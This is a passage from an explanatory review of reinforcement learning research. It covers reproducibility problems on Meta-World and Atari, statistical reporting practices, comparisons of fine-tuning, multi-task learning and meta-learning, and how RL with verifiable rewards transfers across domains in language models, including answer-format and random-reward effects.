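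The V1 scores for PaCo and MOORE call for some caution. McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, so both ran on V1 with settings chosen for V2. Poor tuning could explain some of PaCo's drop to 26.2%.

*Meta-World+* also gives inconsistent figures in two places. Its replication appendix lists PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6%, not 85.4%. The V2 rerun is close to 71.6% but about 12 points below 85.4%. On MT50 with V2 rewards, the main table lists MOORE at 65.3%, about level with soft modularisation at 65.8%. The appendix instead lists MOORE at 72.0%, close to its published 72.9%. MT10 therefore provides better evidence than MT50 that MOORE has no real advantage.

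### PCGrad's missing points

The same appendix lists PCGrad's published success rates as 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50. With V1 rewards, McLean and colleagues got 70.5% and 45.8%, similar to what another group found in 2021. They suspect the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

Even so, PCGrad and soft modularisation were the two best methods on MT10 with either set of rewards. They also did best on MT50, although their lead was much smaller with the V2 rewards. This seems to conflict with Kurin and colleagues' finding that PCGrad was not significantly better than adding up the task losses.

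The two studies made different comparisons, however. Kurin and colleagues normalised each task's rewards and tuned the plain agent's regularisation. In McLean and colleagues' V1 experiments, the critic's high loss suggests that large differences in reward scale remained. Kurin and colleagues suspect that PCGrad may partly compensate for such differences. This would explain why PCGrad's lead shrank with V2 rewards, but not why soft modularisation, which does not alter the gradients, also did well on V1.

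PCGrad could also have a modest advantage that Kurin and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a statistically insignificant result does not show that there is no effect.

### RL² and MAML

McLean and colleagues compared the two main meta-learning methods, MAML and RL², with V1 and V2 rewards on the ML10 and ML45 test tasks. RL² did much worse with V1 rewards than with V2. They found no statistical difference between MAML on V1, MAML on V2 and RL² on V2.

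They offer an explanation based on how these agents use rewards. Both agents estimated returns with a linear function fitted directly to each new batch of data, rather than with a trained critic network. This function adjusts quickly to the size of the rewards. But RL², unlike MAML, also receives its last reward as an input, and with V1 this number can exceed 1,000. A comparison on V1 alone could therefore make MAML look like the better method when RL² only needed its reward input rescaled.

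Even a reference to "the Meta-World paper" can be ambiguous, because the conference version reports V1 results and a later preprint reports V2 results.

Success on the test tasks was modest with both reward sets. McLean and colleagues also created ML25, an intermediate set with 25 training tasks, and found that MAML learned new tasks about equally well after training on 10, 25 or 45.

### Copied baselines

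Other researchers have also had trouble matching Meta-World's original results. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference between their baseline scores and the original ones to the new reward functions. Their RL² agent, which used V2 rewards, succeeded on only 10% of attempts at the ML45 test tasks. But V2 rewards improved RL² in the *Meta-World+* experiments, so they may not be the main reason for this low score. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues had not tuned their agents and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the baselines.

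Copying published scores avoids this problem but creates others. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023) took their ML1 baseline scores from the Meta-World paper because they found the results sensitive to settings and "hard to reproduce". Their method, MoSS, had a success rate of 100% at pushing and at pick-and-place, where RL² scored 96% and 98%. At reaching, MoSS scored 86% and RL² scored 100%. The MoSS scores come from its first episode on each task and the RL² scores from its tenth, so MoSS adapts quickly. However, the differences of 4 and 2 points are too small to rank methods that ran in different code.

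Research on transfer learning is even less standardised. *Procedural Content Generation* (Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat, 2021) surveyed 270 papers and found that most compared their methods with baselines the researchers had defined themselves. Only 15 papers published source code. In 137 of the 270, the researchers chose the source task by hand, which makes it hard to tell how well the method would work with a less suitable one.

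The choice of measure also affects how successful transfer appears. In the survey, 146 papers reported reaching a target score sooner and 135 reported better initial performance, but only 85 reported better final performance. Just 27 reported improvements on all four of the survey's measures.

### Random seeds

A random seed determines an agent's initial weights and many of the chance events during training. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, ten times on the simulated cheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that they looked like the results of different algorithms.

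There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so some divisions will show a striking difference by chance. Researchers who run each method only five times can't tell whether they got an unusual group. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own paper.

The following invented example gives success rates, in per cent, for eight runs of two methods.

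| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 58 | 62 | 60 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 76 | 72 |
| Method B | 70 | 66 | 74 | 60 | 56 | 64 | 57 | 97 |

The ranking depends on which runs a paper includes and how it summarises them:

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of runs 1–3 | 60 | 70 |
| Mean of runs 4–6 | 72 | 60 |
| Mean of all eight | 68 | 68 |
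| Interquartile mean of all eight | 69 | 65 |
| Best run | 76 | 97 |

A laboratory that stopped after three runs would conclude that B was 10 points better, while one that happened to get runs 4 to 6 would find A 12 points better.

### Tuning and code

Settings can matter even more than seeds. When Henderson and colleagues tested PPO on a one-legged hopping robot, its average return was 2,790 with two hidden layers of 64 units. With layers of 400 and 300 units and the other settings unchanged, the average return fell to 61. The larger network probably needed different values for those other settings. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore make a new method look much better than it is. Xin and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the multi-task optimisers.

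Different implementations of the same algorithm can also give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three TRPO codebases on the cheetah task with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A reimplemented baseline therefore needs to match the original results before it can serve as a fair comparison. For PCGrad, this check is impossible if the original version of the benchmark no longer exists.

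The choice of environment can also reverse a ranking. The return of DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, was about four times that of TRPO on the cheetah task but only a little over half on the hopping robot task. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG was less reliable in environments with unstable dynamics, so reporting only the cheetah result would have been misleading.

### Best checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during training. Some papers report the best score from any checkpoint instead of the score at the end. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 60% and researchers test it 20 times during training, with 50 episodes each time. The best of the 20 scores will be about 73% on average, even though the agent has not improved. Testing more often would raise this figure.

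Reporting scores in a way similar to taking the maximum has reversed at least one published ranking. CURL and DER are two algorithms for learning Atari games from little experience. CURL's published results were reported this way, which made it look better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results. Their experiments strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm.

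Choosing the best runs has a similar effect. Henderson and colleagues note that papers often selected the top few runs from a larger number. For example, the scores for progressive networks average the best 3 of 25 runs.

### Interquartile means and intervals

Agarwal and colleagues measured how many runs a reliable comparison requires. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game, then drew smaller samples from these runs. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. This median varied so much between samples that a reliable comparison would need about 50 to 100 runs, which is too many for most research projects.

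They recommend the interquartile mean instead, calculated over the pooled scores from all tasks and runs. An exceptional result, such as method B's 97% in the example above, barely affects it. It also uses more of the data than the median, so researchers can detect an improvement with fewer runs.

However, the interquartile mean can hide consistent failures. If a robot agent always solves eight tasks and always fails at two, the failures are a fifth of the pooled scores and all fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. The interquartile mean is therefore 100%, although the average success rate is 80%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest reporting the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. With a target of 100%, this agent's gap would be 20 percentage points.

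Any such summary needs an interval to show its uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues use the bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. For each task, draw a new set of runs at random from the actual runs, with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the new set.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The method works well with ten runs per task, but with three it gives intervals that are too narrow. In the invented example, the two intervals would overlap heavily, so even A's 4-point lead in interquartile mean would be weak evidence that A is better.

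Many published improvements look uncertain when analysed in this way. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were meant to improve on. On Procgen, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of beating prioritised level replay, although its paper had reported an improvement. McLean and colleagues followed these recommendations in *Meta-World+*, using ten seeds per method.

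### Guarantees for unseen tasks

More seeds make a score on a fixed set of tasks more reliable, but they do not show how an agent would do on other tasks. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, provide a way to calculate this for a policy that has finished training, whatever algorithm trained it:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the task distribution and run the policy many times on each.
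2. For each task, use these runs to calculate a lower bound on the policy's true performance. Each bound is correct with probability at least 1 − β.
3. Choose a required level of performance and count how many of the lower bounds fall below it.
4. From this count, calculate the largest share of the distribution, ε, on which the policy might plausibly fall short.

This guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy reaches the required level on at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks in the distribution.

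The calculation is simplest if the policy's true performance on each sampled task is known and it passes all of them. If it would fail on a share ε of the task distribution, the chance of drawing n tasks without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level, gives the largest plausible ε. With 200 tasks and 99% confidence, ε is about 2.3%, so the policy should pass at least 97.7% of tasks in the distribution.

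In practice, performance on each task is only an estimate, and some of the lower bounds could be wrong. With β = 0.0001, the value Schnitzer and colleagues use, their formula gives about 93% for the same 200 tasks.

The number of tasks therefore limits what a benchmark can show. Even if an agent passed all five held-out tasks of ML10 or ML45 and its true performance on each were known, this would show with 99% confidence only that it could pass at least about 40% of the tasks in the distribution. That conclusion also requires the five tasks to be a random sample, but the benchmark's designers selected them.

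Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in a grid-world, on two simulated robots whose mass and size varied, and on navigation tasks with different instructions about which zones to visit or avoid. They compared the guarantees with estimates from 10 million runs in each environment. The guarantees held in every case and were usually close to the estimates, especially for performance levels that the policy reached on most tasks.

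The guarantee applies only to new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the sampled tasks. For a robot tested with different masses and sizes, it covers other masses and sizes drawn in the same way, but not a new kind of task. It also does not cover a move from simulation to a real robot, which Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work.

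## Direct comparisons of the three routes

Papers on transfer, multi-task learning and meta-learning mostly compare new methods with others of the same family. Comparing the three routes requires training them on the same tasks and testing them on the same unseen ones. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) did this on three benchmarks in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They suspected that meta-learning looked better than fine-tuning in reinforcement learning only because researchers had mostly tested it on variations of the training tasks. In image recognition, plain pretraining followed by fine-tuning had already matched more complex meta-learning methods.

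### Fine-tuning against three meta-learners

Mandi and colleagues compared multi-task pretraining with three meta-learning methods: Reptile, which learns starting weights; PEARL, which infers a vector describing the task; and RL², which adapts through a recurrent memory. On each benchmark, every method used the same underlying algorithm.

| | Coinrun (a Procgen game) | RLBench | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
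| Training tasks | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 10 tasks | up to 10 games |
| Held-out tasks | 20 levels | 5 tasks, one at a time | 5 games |
| Meta-learners | Reptile, RL² | Reptile, PEARL | Reptile, PEARL |
| Underlying algorithm | PPO | C2F-ARM, for robot arms with cameras | Rainbow, an improved DQN |
| Experience of each held-out task | 2 million steps | practice, plus 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | 100,000 steps |

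The multi-task and Reptile agents fine-tuned their weights on each held-out task. PEARL and RL² kept their weights fixed and adapted only through the experience they gathered.

In Coinrun, an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. The multi-task agent learned the unseen levels fastest and finished with the highest reward, however many levels it had trained on. The Reptile agent also improved but did worse, and RL² did not improve. Training on more levels helped the multi-task agent both before and after fine-tuning.

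On RLBench, the agents had five demonstrations of each training task. Without demonstrations of the test task, the multi-task and Reptile agents did about equally well, and much better than PEARL or an agent trained from scratch. Demonstrations of the test task helped the agent trained from scratch more than the pretrained agents, which seem to have already learned much of what a demonstration would teach.

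Before fine-tuning, the multi-task agent pushed an unseen button 63% of the time and picked up an unseen cup 36% of the time, but almost always failed at the other three tasks. The agent uses C2F-ARM, which first picks out a region of the scene, then zooms in to choose an exact gripper position. Fine-tuning only the zoomed-in stage worked almost as well as fine-tuning both, which suggests that the agent had already learned which objects to approach.

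On Atari, no form of pretraining consistently beat training from scratch. A Reptile agent pretrained on ten games did clearly better on Assault but worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Pretraining may have been too short, at 1 million steps for up to ten games, and the games may have too little in common. Since pretraining hardly helped, the Atari results are weak evidence about which kind of pretraining is best.

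### Fixed weights and recognisable tasks

The methods differed in how they pretrained and in whether they could update their weights at test time. Only the comparison with Reptile isolates the effect of pretraining, because the Reptile agents fine-tuned in the same way as the multi-task agents. Multi-task pretraining did better than Reptile on Coinrun and about as well on RLBench.

When Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained PEARL agent on three of the unseen Atari games, it did about as well as the other two pretrained agents. PEARL's earlier failure therefore came largely from the second difference, its fixed weights.

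PEARL also had little need to learn to adapt, because Mandi and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can tell apart from a single observation. Their multi-task agent needs no task label for the same reason. On RLBench, PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve. Mandi and colleagues suspect that it never learned to use its experience because it could already recognise each task by sight. PEARL did adapt in a separate test with buttons of different colours, so their implementation could handle variations of one task.

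The study ran RL² only on Coinrun, because the algorithms used on the other two benchmarks learn from old experience and the original RL² does not. Coinrun levels are variations of one game, so the study did not test RL² on a new kind of task. With 100 training levels, RL² did not learn even the training levels well, averaging a reward of 4.7 against the multi-task agent's 9.7. With 10,000 levels the two were about equal, at 7.8 and 7.5, so poor training cannot explain why RL² failed to adapt there.

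A better explanation is that Coinrun gives an agent little to remember. Alver and Precup (2020), in *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original game requires no exploration, so a first attempt at a level reveals little that would help in the second. The test also allowed at least 2,000 attempts at each level, because it ran for 2 million steps and a Coinrun episode lasts at most 1,000. Fine-tuning can use all of these attempts, while RL² trains an agent to improve over a short series of them.

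Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few to learn the best features for adapting. Their paper reports five runs for Coinrun and RLBench in the figure captions but three in the checklist.

### Equal experience during pretraining

Gao and Sener (2020), in *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning*, controlled the amount of training experience more carefully. They compared MAML with domain randomisation, which trains one policy to do well on average across randomly drawn tasks and so amounts to multi-task training without task labels. Because MAML collects data both before and after its inner step, they gave domain randomisation twice as many rounds to equalise the number of simulator steps.

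The experiments used eight sets of tasks, four with walking robots and four from Meta-World, and ran each method with both PPO and TRPO. After training, each policy was tested on 1,000 tasks, with up to five updates per task and 10 or 20 episodes per update.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical properties of a hopping or walking robot | plain training did better |
| A two-legged walker's target speed | about equal, or plain training better |
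| A cheetah's target speed | MAML did better with enough training and at least one test update |
| Object and goal positions in pushing or reaching | about equal, or plain training better, for most of training |
| Kind of task, ML10 | MAML did better with enough training, though some differences were within the noise |
| Kind of task, ML45 | the lead changed during training |

The plain TRPO policy did not adapt at test time, because Gao and Sener set its learning rate to zero there. It still matched or beat MAML on most sets of tasks. Either these tasks needed little adaptation or MAML's updates were not very useful. Only the PPO half of the experiment compares MAML with plain training followed by fine-tuning.

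Gao and Sener explain the results as a trade-off between two sources of error. MAML optimises the right objective, performance after adaptation, but this objective is harder to optimise. In the theory they cite, the number of samples needed to bring the gradient down to size ε grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for ordinary training and 1/ε⁶ for MAML. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many samples for ordinary training and 64 times as many for MAML.

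In simulations of linear regression, ordinary training gave a lower error after adaptation than MAML when there were few tasks and few data points per task, but a higher error when there were many of both. The earlier example with two losses used exact gradients for MAML, so it showed only the advantage of MAML's better objective.

### Ten million steps against a few episodes

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports fine-tuning results on Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 sets for MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model, and for a Q-learning agent with the same network but no planning. The table shows success rates in per cent. The MAML and RL² scores come from the Meta-World paper.

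| Set and stage | MAML | RL² | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML10, training tasks | 44.4 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 97.6 |
| ML10, new tasks, zero-shot | not reported | not reported | 6.8 | 26.5 |
| ML10, new tasks, after a few episodes | 31.6 | 35.8 | not reported | not reported |
| ML10, new tasks, after fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 80.1 | 94.1 |
| ML45, training tasks | 40.7 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 77.2 |
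| ML45, new tasks, zero-shot | not reported | not reported | 10.8 | 17.7 |
| ML45, new tasks, after a few episodes | 39.9 | 33.3 | not reported | not reported |
| ML45, new tasks, after fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | 78.1 | 76.7 |

Mandi and colleagues cite the study by Anand and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning works better than RL² and MAML. But fine-tuning used 10 million steps on the test tasks, while the meta-learners had only a few episodes. Anand and colleagues themselves say that the test scores are not directly comparable. The meta-learners also trained for about 400 million steps with exact object positions, while MuZero trained for 50 million steps from camera images.

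A fairer comparison is between pretrained agents and agents trained from scratch on the same test tasks. The pretrained agents failed less during fine-tuning, but Anand and colleagues describe this as only weak positive transfer. Much of MuZero's 94.1% probably comes from the 10 million steps of practice on the test tasks.

They suggest that exploration may be what limits transfer. A pretrained agent may know how objects move, but it still has to discover what earns reward in the new task. Meta-learning may teach agents to explore better, which could explain why MAML and RL² did better after a few episodes than MuZero did without any.

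Training MuZero to predict its own future features raised its score on unseen Procgen levels from 0.50 to 0.64 (out of a maximum of 1), but additional prediction objectives gave no benefit on new tasks in Meta-World.

### All three routes with the same demonstrations

In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) compared all three routes with equal amounts of adaptation data. They created 154 variants of three simulated robots by changing the mass or length of a limb, the range of a joint, or the friction with the floor. For each variant, they trained an expert with soft actor-critic and recorded 100 demonstrations. The agents being compared then had to imitate these experts.

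The transfer agent learned to control the standard robot through reinforcement learning and was then fine-tuned on demonstrations from a variant. The meta-learner trained with first-order MAML on demonstrations from many variants. The multi-task agent trained on the same demonstrations, but without MAML's inner loop. These two agents were tested on a category of variant they had not trained on, such as changes in friction after training only on changes in mass, length and joint range. All three agents adapted with 20 passes through the same demonstrations.

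The table gives the average error in imitating the expert's actions, over three runs.

| Robot | Transfer, 1 demonstration | Meta-learning, 1 demonstration | Transfer, 10 demonstrations | Meta-learning, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Cheetah | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Walker | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The cheetah's error of 0.01 is probably a misprint, because it is lower than the error with ten demonstrations. On the other two robots, meta-learning had a clear advantage with one demonstration and a small advantage with ten. Patacchiola and colleagues found no significant difference with 25 or 50.

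The multi-task agent did about as well as the meta-learner or slightly better with one demonstration, and did best of all with 25 or 50 demonstrations. Both had the same training data, so the meta-learner's advantage over the transfer agent seems to come from training on many variants and not from the inner loop. Training on a single source task may still be the practical choice when other variants are hard to create and there are plenty of demonstrations.

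Adapting only the last layer of the transfer agent worked worse than training a new network from scratch. This differs from the results for ANIL, whose outer loop trains the earlier layers to support a last layer that adapts.

Anand and colleagues thought that the difficulty of exploration might limit transfer. In this experiment, none of the agents had to explore, because the demonstrations contained the right actions.

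### When the agent has to search

The ten-door example shows why exploration can favour meta-learning. If the agent has no label, multi-task training can provide no better starting point for fine-tuning than a policy that opens doors at random. This policy has a 35% chance of never finding the reward in ten episodes, which would leave a basic policy-gradient update with nothing to learn from. Even if one success were enough to teach the agent the right door, its total reward over the ten episodes would average only 4.1, compared with 5.5 for an agent that remembers which doors it has tried. Over 1,000 episodes, the averages would be 991 and 995.5, so memory would make little difference.

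Alver and Precup tested RL² on a problem of this kind. They changed Coinrun so that the coin was at the far left or far right of the level, and the agent could see only a small area around itself. They also used Heist, in which the agent collects keys to unlock doors and reach a gem. Each trial consisted of two episodes in the same level. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent explored unseen levels in the first episode and went straight to the coin or gem in the second.

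In this study, the RL² agent had to find the coin, and it learned to do so when it had enough training levels. With few levels it overfitted badly, and it needed about 10,000 to close the generalisation gap, as ordinary agents do. Mandi and colleagues incorrectly cite the study as showing that RL² fails on levels where the coin is visible at the start.

Exploration was harder to learn when mistakes ended the episode. In Heist, agents trained on easy levels could handle harder ones. In the modified Coinrun, a careless move could kill the agent before it had learned anything useful for the second episode, and training only on easy levels was not enough. RL² was the only one of several meta-learners that Alver and Precup managed to train on these games. They did not include a fine-tuned multi-task agent, but two episodes would give such an agent very little data to learn from.

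MAML's success with the cheetah's hidden running direction and RL²'s faster second attempts in mazes fit the same pattern.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to longer searches. The agent uses a small network as its memory and updates it with gradient steps during each episode. It also stores a summary of each episode and retrieves the relevant ones through attention. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, the agent kept exploring new areas over ten episodes and outperformed meta-learners with transformer memories.

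METTA also succeeded on more than 50% of attempts at the new tasks in ML10 and ML45. Najar and colleagues let their agents see the goal coordinates on these sets, which are hidden under the standard rules, so this score is not comparable with RL²'s published 35.8%. The result still shows that a meta-learner can make progress on new kinds of manipulation task. They compared METTA only with other meta-learners, so it is unclear how a fine-tuned multi-task agent would do with the same amount of experience.

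### Combining routes

Meta-learning can also prepare an agent for fine-tuning. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) pretrained agents to adapt within a few episodes to goals they set themselves, then fine-tuned them on 2,048 fixed environments. These agents outperformed agents trained from scratch for up to 1 billion steps, as well as agents pretrained with DIAYN, which learns a variety of skills without rewards and gave only a brief advantage over training from scratch. The same pretrained policy was also a better starting point for further meta-learning, for up to 5 billion steps. The experiment did not include ordinary multi-task pretraining, so it does not show whether that or meta-learning better prepares an agent for long fine-tuning.

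Other recent work leaves out meta-learning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues fine-tuned only multi-task agents on their 28 held-out tasks. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) provides 6,000 simulated buildings in which an agent controls heating and cooling. The benchmark is designed for research on all three routes, but its first experiments do not include a meta-learner.

In those experiments, agents trained on a single house controlled that house's temperature best. Of two agents trained on many houses, the one that received details such as floor area and year of construction did better on 100 unseen houses, although both did badly on a few. A meta-learner without these details would have to infer the relevant differences from how each house responds, so the benchmark could test how well memory substitutes for them.

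### Which route suits which conditions

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how much experience the agent gets on the new task. Whether the agent has to search for information also matters.

| Conditions | Best-supported choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long practice on each new task, and tasks that the agent can recognise by sight | multi-task pretraining, then fine-tuning | Mandi and colleagues on Coinrun and RLBench |
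| Only a few episodes, and a goal that the agent must find | meta-learning with memory, if there are enough training tasks | Alver and Precup; Duan and colleagues |
| Robots that differ only in physical properties, with limited pretraining | multi-task training, perhaps with no adaptation | Gao and Sener |
| One demonstration of a variation | multi-task or meta-learned pretraining | Patacchiola and colleagues |
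| At least 25 demonstrations, but only one source task | fine-tuning from that task | Patacchiola and colleagues |
| Tasks with little in common | training from scratch | Mandi and colleagues on Atari |

These recommendations do not account for the experience used in pretraining. On Coinrun, pretraining took 100 million steps, enough to train from scratch on 50 levels with 2 million steps each. The test used only 20 levels, so the pretrained agents used more experience in total than agents trained from scratch.

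## The three routes in training language models

Training a large language model can combine all three routes. The model first learns from text, then practises on problems from several domains, and in some recent methods it also learns to use its own failed attempts. Published comparisons mostly use open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

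### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, works as follows:

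1. Draw a problem and let the model write a group of answers to it, for example 16.
2. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average reward. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO usually rescales these scores as well.)
4. Make the tokens in answers with positive scores more likely and those in the others less likely, with a limit on how much each update can change a token's probability.

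The group average replaces the critic. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Language models transfer what they learn in pretraining to reinforcement learning. A model that started with random weights would almost never write a correct answer, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning on several domains is multi-task learning, and the wording of each problem serves as the task label. Training becomes meta-learning when the model gets several attempts at a problem and learns to improve on the earlier ones. Those attempts stay in the text the model reads, which serves as its memory.

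### Training on one domain and testing on others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", which mostly means working out what a program does without running it. They trained two base models from the open Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

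Scores in mathematics, code and science improved considerably after training on other domains. Logic, simulation and table scores improved much less unless the model had trained on the domain being tested. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already covered mathematics, code and science well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what the model had learned. Even in mathematics and code, transfer helped less on the harder tests.

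The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. When trained on harder mathematics problems rather than a mixture of difficulties, the 7-billion-weight model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy worked solutions from a larger model, while reinforcement learning rewarded its own correct answers. The table gives the average percentage score for each of three groups of four tests. The planning test ACPBench had a large effect on its group's average, so the table also shows that average without it.

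| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and other tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had similar effects on mathematics but very different effects on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0%. A survey of more than 20 released models showed the same pattern, though those models also differed in ways other than training method.

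Huan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning because the model learns from its own answers and so changes less. Its token probabilities did stay much closer to those of the original model. Their measure of change inside the network supports the explanation less strongly. On mathematics, the change was 8.5 with reinforcement learning and 19.2 with supervised fine-tuning, but on the last group of tests, where the scores differed most, the two changes were almost the same (36.9 and 38.2).

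Training on mathematics does not always help in other domains. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in that domain by 1.74 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 0.31. With more training, the gains in mathematics grew and scores elsewhere fell further, until both levelled off after about one pass through the data.

### Answer format

A model can also score higher on an unfamiliar test without giving better answers. The program that marks the test has to find the answer in the model's text, and many such programs look first for a box, a piece of formatting common in mathematics. If a model states in a plain sentence that option B is correct, a program that looks only for boxes marks it wrong. If the model learns to box its answers from training on mathematics, the program marks the same answer correct.

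Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect on four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, each pair a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points when marked by programs from public code. When one program read both boxed and unboxed answers, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the original gain. The figure was 77% when language models read the answers independently.

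For a pair of models with 32 billion weights and a different training recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the gain. The base model in that pair already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to. The share of the gain due to format therefore depends on the models, the prompt and the marking program, and Lyu does not estimate it for any published score.

Format might explain part of the ACPBench result. The score rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with both training methods, although all the training problems were mathematical. Nobody seems to have re-marked those answers in this way. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk in their own study by training until scores levelled off and by checking that the larger model, which follows instructions better, showed the same pattern.

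### Random rewards

A model may improve after training on code without having learned anything from the code. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some of them useless as feedback. The table shows the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain, percentage points |
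|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. On that test, the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

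A partial explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of its answers without code. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

Shao and colleagues found that even when rewards are random, GRPO's limit on probability changes favours behaviour that is already common. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has moved further than that, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further away and keeps those that would pull it back. A token with a probability of 0.01 can cross either limit, so the upward and downward pulls roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11%, so it can cross only the lower limit, and the net effect is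 to raise its probability.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A third explanation is that misleading rewards harm stronger models less, because more of the answers rewarded by chance are right.

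That third explanation cannot be complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages of pretraining, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, so something other than the quality of the rewarded answers must matter in the models. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and limits on updates.

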